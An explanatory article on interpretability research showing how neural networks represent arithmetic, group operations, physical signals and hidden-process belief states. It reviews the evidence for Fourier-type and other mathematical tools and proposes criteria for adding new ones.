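For u = i, the weights are 1, i, −1, −i. Their real parts, 1, 0, −1, 0, form a cosine, and their imaginary parts, 0, 1, 0, −1, form a sine. The argument uses no training data and no assumption that the weights form waves. For groups in which order matters, matrices replace u.

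Marchetti and colleagues also proved that we can recover an unknown group from the weights of a nearly invariant network, if the weights for different elements are close enough to right angles. To combine two elements, we multiply their weights frequency by frequency and look for the element whose weights are closest to the result. On a clock with four positions, the weights of position 1 are 1, i, −1, −i. Squaring each weight gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which are the weights of position 2, so 1 + 1 = 2. In experiments, this procedure recovered the complete tables of three small groups, including the six shuffles of three cards. It usually still worked when the researchers added moderate noise to the training data. But training directly rewarded invariance and right angles, and the researchers fixed the number and sizes of the representations in advance, which made the task easier.

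The theorem gives only limited support for a short list of tools. It requires complex weights, while most networks use real ones. Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether it extends to attention, and it doesn't cover localised waves, such as the short stripes that image networks use to detect edges. It also applies to networks that are already invariant, and doesn't show that training makes them so. Clock addition has a suitable symmetry, since raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. But the networks that researchers have read use real weights, so the theorem suggests why they use waves without proving that they must.

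### The same waves in a model that draws its answers

If the task determines the mathematics, the same waves should appear in very different kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* tests this with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

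With one fixed picture per letter, the model learned to add pairs it had not seen, using frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Attention worked with waves in each number separately, but just before the nonlinear function, products such as cos wa · sin wb had mostly replaced these waves. The formulas for adding angles accounted for 87% to 96% of the variance along the directions linked to the correct picture. This model is closer to the textbook clock than the transformers in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc at the same point.

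With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the model generalised only after the researchers added a layer of neurons before attention, and it then got 94% of new pairs right. They also replaced the half-finished drawing with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model could correct the letter early in the 50 drawing steps, but never from step 20 onwards. It lost this ability at about the point where the wave pattern broke up, across several moduli and two sets of characters. The waves therefore don't depend on the network producing a list of scores. But the task was still modular addition, so the experiment can't show how many tools other tasks need.

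### One circle or maximal separation

The theory of neural collapse predicts that a network that sorts inputs into K classes ends up with K output directions as far apart as possible, which takes K − 1 dimensions. For addition modulo 97, that would be 96 dimensions, but Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, found output weights and embeddings on circles, which need only two.

To explain this, they added each arrangement's error to the penalty that weight decay puts on it. Greater separation reduces the error by an amount that approaches a constant as K grows, but the extra penalty grows in proportion to K. For 97 classes and one typical scale of the logits, the widely separated arrangement lowers the error by 0.236, but its penalty is 96.5, compared with 13.9 for the circle. The circle therefore has the lower total if the strength of weight decay is above 0.236/82.6, or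 about 0.003.

They also explain why the output weights settle before the embeddings. Training signals reach the embeddings only through the output weights, so once the output weights lie in a plane, the signals push the embeddings only within a matching plane. Weight decay then shrinks the parts of the embeddings outside that plane.

The comparison covers only two candidates, and both consist of waves. When a network uses every frequency equally modulo 7, the right answer scores 3 and each wrong answer scores −0.5. The ratio, 1 to −1/6, is the same as for seven directions spread as far apart as possible. The choice is therefore between one frequency and all of them, and the Fourier transform describes both. Nanda and colleagues' network, with five frequencies in ten dimensions, lies in between. Tan and colleagues also take as an observed fact that the output directions end up in a plane,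 so they explain why the directions form a circle within that plane better than why they lie in a plane at all.

### Predicting the coordinates from the training data

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to derive the waves without assuming symmetry or Fourier analysis. For each first number x, they made a table of how often each second number y occurs with each answer z. In clock addition, z is always x places after y, so each table acts as a shift. If the weights start small, these tables determine the largest part of the weights' early changes.

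The next step is to find lists of numbers that every table multiplies by a constant. For shifts, these lists are the waves because, as in the symmetry argument, enough shifts bring a list back to its start. With the waves as coordinates, each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

The method can also predict coordinates for other tasks before training. XOR of two whole numbers compares them bit by bit and writes 1 where the bits differ. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so the result is 110, or 6. For two-bit numbers, the tables for XOR leave four lists unchanged except perhaps for their sign:

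- 1, 1, 1, 1
- 1, −1, 1, −1
- 1, 1, −1, −1
- 1, −1, −1, 1

These lists form a Hadamard basis. Wang and colleagues predicted that networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 would learn the six-bit version of this basis. As predicted, the neurons that grew during training tended to concentrate on a single list.

XOR is a group operation, and the Hadamard basis is that group's Fourier basis. Someone who knew only sines and cosines would therefore count the Hadamard basis as a second tool, unless they learned enough group theory to see both as Fourier bases.

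The derivation has been less successful at predicting individual neurons. In a test with 50 neurons and modulus 7, only about half settled on a dominant frequency. The simplified equations predicted the right frequency for 93% of those, while guessing among three frequencies would be right about a third of the time. The equations also imply that the neurons' nonlinear function needs a squared term near zero. Tanh has none, and Wang and colleagues' tanh networks generalised poorly. But the tanh networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* did well, so this explanation can't hold for every kind of training.

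The June 2026 theorem on groups, which assigns each neuron a single irreducible representation, extends such predictions to all finite groups. Together, these results make a good case that one general tool covers a family of tasks, though the researchers already knew the structure of all the tasks they studied.

### Multiplication when some numbers have no inverse

Tasks that don't form a group are a harder test for the first view. Multiplication modulo 15 is one such task. Both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 leave a remainder of 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. The trace reading of group networks scores each candidate answer using its inverse, but some answers, such as 12, have no inverse.

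*Multiplication Beyond Groups*, a July 2026 paper, proposes that networks get around this by sorting numbers according to the largest divisor they share with the modulus. Modulo 15, there are four classes:

| Largest shared divisor | Numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 14 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| 5 | 5, 10 |
| 15 | 0 |

The second class does form a group under multiplication, with 6 playing the role of 1. For example, 6 × 9 = 54, which leaves 9, and 6 × 12 = 72, which leaves 12. Each number also has a local inverse, a number in the same class that multiplies with it to give 6. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves 6.

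To multiply 4 by 3, the proposed method works as follows:

1. Find the class of the answer. The number 4 shares no divisor above 1 with 15, and 3 shares the divisor 3, so the answer is 3, 6, 9 or 12.
2. Multiply the product, 12, by the local inverse of each candidate. Only the right answer gives 6.
3. Score the results with a wave that peaks at 6. The powers of 3 run 3, 9, 12, 6 and then repeat, so the class is a clock with four positions, and a cosine over these positions can provide the score.

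| Candidate | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its local inverse | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 12 times the local inverse | 9 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Score | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's main network multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, so there are eight classes. The largest has 80 numbers and the smallest contains only 0. The embeddings showed no clear pattern when the numbers were in numerical order. When the researchers reordered the numbers in each class by its group structure, as the powers of 3 do in the example, a few frequencies stood out. In the largest class, 8 of the 79 frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the variance in the embeddings, and in each of the next four classes by size, four to seven frequencies accounted for at least 94%. Larger classes reused frequencies from the smaller ones. One attention head responded mainly to which classes the inputs belonged to, while the other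 three showed finer patterns within the classes.

The local-inverse formula explained 71.2% of the variance in the logits for the largest class and 99.4% for a class with only two numbers. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because subtracting the average of two logits leaves only one independent number to explain.

This is weaker evidence than researchers have for clock addition. The results come from one random start unless the paper states otherwise. They are only correlations, since nobody changed the network's states to see whether the answer changed as predicted. The researchers did not work out how the neurons combine the two inputs. The method also needs a square-free modulus, meaning one that no square above 1 divides, as is true of about 61% of whole numbers. The number 12 is not square-free, because 4 divides it. Modulo 12, the numbers 2 and 10 form a class, but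 2 × 2 = 4 falls outside it, so the class has no local group.

The paper therefore provides some support for each view. Applying the usual Fourier transform to all 165 numbers would have produced bands that were hard to interpret, so the task did need an extra idea. But the idea was to sort the numbers into classes and apply an old tool to each class.

### Filters and polynomials in a physics network

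The neural network DEERNet performs a task further from arithmetic. Chemists attach two magnetic tags to a molecule and record a signal that oscillates faster the closer together the tags are. DEERNet turns this noisy signal into a distribution of likely distances between the tags. In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) examined a version with two layers of weights.

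The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so the raw weights look like noise. Amey and colleagues searched for rotated coordinates in which the signals between the layers were as smooth as possible. After a Fourier transform, the first layer turned out to do three things:

- It removed high frequencies, which are mostly noise.
- It removed the constant part of the signal, which carries no information about distance.
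- It rearranged the remaining frequencies roughly by their cube roots. This makes sense because the signal's frequency depends on the cube of the distance.

The second layer took in slightly distorted sine waves and put out what looked like distorted Chebyshev polynomials. Chebyshev polynomials are a family that starts 1, x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x. The network used only the more slowly varying curves, which kept its output smooth.

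Amey and colleagues then built a replacement from standard filters and a distance transform. It performed about as well as the network, although they sometimes had to adjust the filters. They also reached the same interpretation for 100 networks trained from different random starts.

However, a search for smooth signals may find waves even where a network has none. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023) proved in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* that, for data without structure, the method matches the network's strongest components with the slowest waves. They therefore compared DEERNet's weights with the equation that describes the physical signal and found similar patterns in both, which supports the filter interpretation. They also recovered the filter more sharply by using ordinary principal components instead of the original search.

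The evidence for Chebyshev polynomials was weaker. The strongest components of the second layer resembled a family of orthogonal polynomials, but each overlapped with several neighbouring Chebyshev polynomials. It is therefore safer to describe the components as orthogonal polynomials than as Chebyshev polynomials.

These curves are also closer to Fourier analysis than they seem. If x is the cosine of an angle, the Chebyshev polynomials in x are the cosines of multiples of that angle. For example, 2x² − 1 is the cosine of twice the angle, and the pizza algorithm requires this same doubling.

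Amey and colleagues reported that their networks had so far produced only mathematics that people already knew. They also found it "discomfiting" how much specialist knowledge they needed to recognise it. A specialist can recognise only familiar mathematics, so a network that used something new might look unreadable.

### Belief states

The clearest example of a tool outside the Fourier family comes from networks that predict sequences. Suppose a machine is in one of two hidden states. In state A, it prints F 90% of the time, and in state B, 30% of the time. After each letter, it switches state with a probability of 10%. Someone who sees only the letters can keep track of the hidden state as follows:

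1. Start with a 50% probability for each state.
2. After an F, multiply each probability by the chance of an F in that state. This gives 0.45 and 0.15, or 75% and 25% once they add up to 1.
3. Allow for a switch. The probability of A becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

After a second F, the probability of A rises to 0.80. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. In general, each token multiplies the belief state by a matrix, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. This resembles a chain of card shuffles, except that the matrices don't usually form a group, because observations can lose information.

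If a process has three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs may form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on such a process. A flat, two-dimensional part of its internal states closely matched the predicted fractal.

Theory can also predict how many dimensions the network needs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking all combinations of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10. When the processes weren't fully independent, networks still began with the smaller representation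 and expanded it later, even though the smaller one made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. A linear formula recovered the beliefs about both with an R-squared of at least 0.992.

The belief states of the three-state process in the 2024 experiment are equivalent to the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only its own predictions would show the same fractal. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed other processes in which belief states and next-token probabilities differ. They gave six open language models 20,000 letters from each of 40 processes, without further training. A linear formula recovered the belief states with a best R-squared of 0.83 to 0.99, which fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the beliefs. Information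 about beliefs beyond the next-token probabilities appeared where the theory predicted it.

Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the models' states. Moving a state to a suitable point in the belief space left the predictions about as good as before, while moving it to an unrelated point made them much worse. But the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well, and the results were weaker in the smallest model.

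The evidence is also weaker for more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states influenced the text. The best layer matched an ideal observer's beliefs with an R-squared of only 0.49. It identified the current state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

The list of tools can grow predictably, as it did with belief states. The Fourier transform wouldn't have revealed the fractal, but researchers could calculate its shape before they looked at the network because they had built the hidden process themselves. They can't do the same for ordinary language, because nobody knows the hidden process behind it.

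### What the evidence supports so far

| Task | Tool | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Addition on a clock | Fourier transform | Strong, with deletion tests in many networks and partial derivations from data |
| Combining card shuffles | Irreducible representations and cosets | Strong for single neurons, but the full reading fits only about half the five-card networks |
| XOR of whole numbers | Hadamard basis | Moderate, with a correct prediction before training but no tests by intervention |
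| Multiplication modulo 165 | Classes by shared divisor, then Fourier | Limited to correlations, mostly from one random start |
| Sums and months in Llama | Waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | Strong, but from one model |
| Counting characters | Curves that weights can rotate | Strong for the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, weaker for the exact shape in Llama |
| Distances from a physical signal | Filters and orthogonal polynomials | Moderate, with a working replacement but some doubt about the polynomials |
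| Predicting a hidden process | Belief states | Strong in small networks, moderate in language models, weaker in natural-looking text |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | None yet for the whole network | ARC had no full explanation in January 2026 |

Most of these tools are forms of Fourier analysis or closely related to it, so the list has grown more slowly than the number of tasks. But the sample of tasks is biased, because researchers prefer tasks whose mathematics they already know and are less likely to publish a reading they couldn't complete.

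### A missing definition

A third view is that interpreters mainly lack a definition of what it means for a network to carry out a computation. The task in the last row of the table supports this view. ARC's hand-built network for it needs only subtraction and maximums, yet the trained network's 432 parameters remain largely unexplained. More mathematics might not help if nobody can specify what would count as an explanation.

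Belief states raise a similar problem. A linear formula can show that a network stores the right probabilities, but not how it updates them. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm for a task can pass an intervention test if the map between the network and the algorithm is complicated enough. This holds no matter which tools the interpreter knows, so a definition would have to limit how complicated the map may be.

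However, a definition would be most useful for judging when a reading is complete, whereas tools help people to find one in the first place. A definition would not have led anyone to put the numbers modulo 113 in order of the powers of 3. People used Euclid's method for more than two thousand years before anyone formally defined "algorithm". Researchers can also decide between particular candidates without a general definition, as they did when they showed that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers.

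### Leaving the search to machines

An AI agent could apply thousands of known transforms and orderings to a network's weights, including many that a human interpreter has never studied. This would help with the problem Amey and colleagues describe, because a chemist would no longer have to recognise a filter by eye. Parts of the work are already automatic. A procedure by Marchetti and colleagues recovers a group's table from the weights without anyone looking for waves, and Tigges and colleagues used one model to predict when another model's neurons would fire.

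A longer search also finds more false patterns. If each of 1,000 unsuitable tools has a 0.1% chance of seeming to fit, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An agent that tries many tools therefore has to report how many it tried and test the one that fits best on networks it didn't use in the search. The agent could also find a pattern that no person understands. That might be enough to predict the network, but it wouldn't let people read it.

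### When to add a tool

Whether a person or a machine proposes a new tool, interpreters can ask the following questions before they add it to the list:

1. Does it make the description shorter overall? The count should include any reordering, sorting or labels that the tool needs. Sorting by shared divisor passes easily, because one rule covers every number.
2. Does it fit better than close alternatives? Good comparisons include the same number of principal components, shuffled data and related families of curves. Chebyshev polynomials have not clearly passed this test, although orthogonal polynomials have.
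3. Could the method of analysis have created the pattern? A search for smooth signals tends to produce waves, so waves found in this way need support from elsewhere.
4. Does changing the network's states in the new coordinates change the output as predicted? Belief states have passed in language models, but shared-divisor classes still need this test.
5. Does it work on networks that played no part in its discovery? The best evidence is a prediction made before training, such as the Hadamard basis for XOR or the ten dimensions for five hidden processes.
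6. Is it a special case of a tool already on the list? If so, it belongs under the general tool, with a note on how to recognise it. The Hadamard basis would go under the Fourier transform for groups, while belief states would get an entry of their own.
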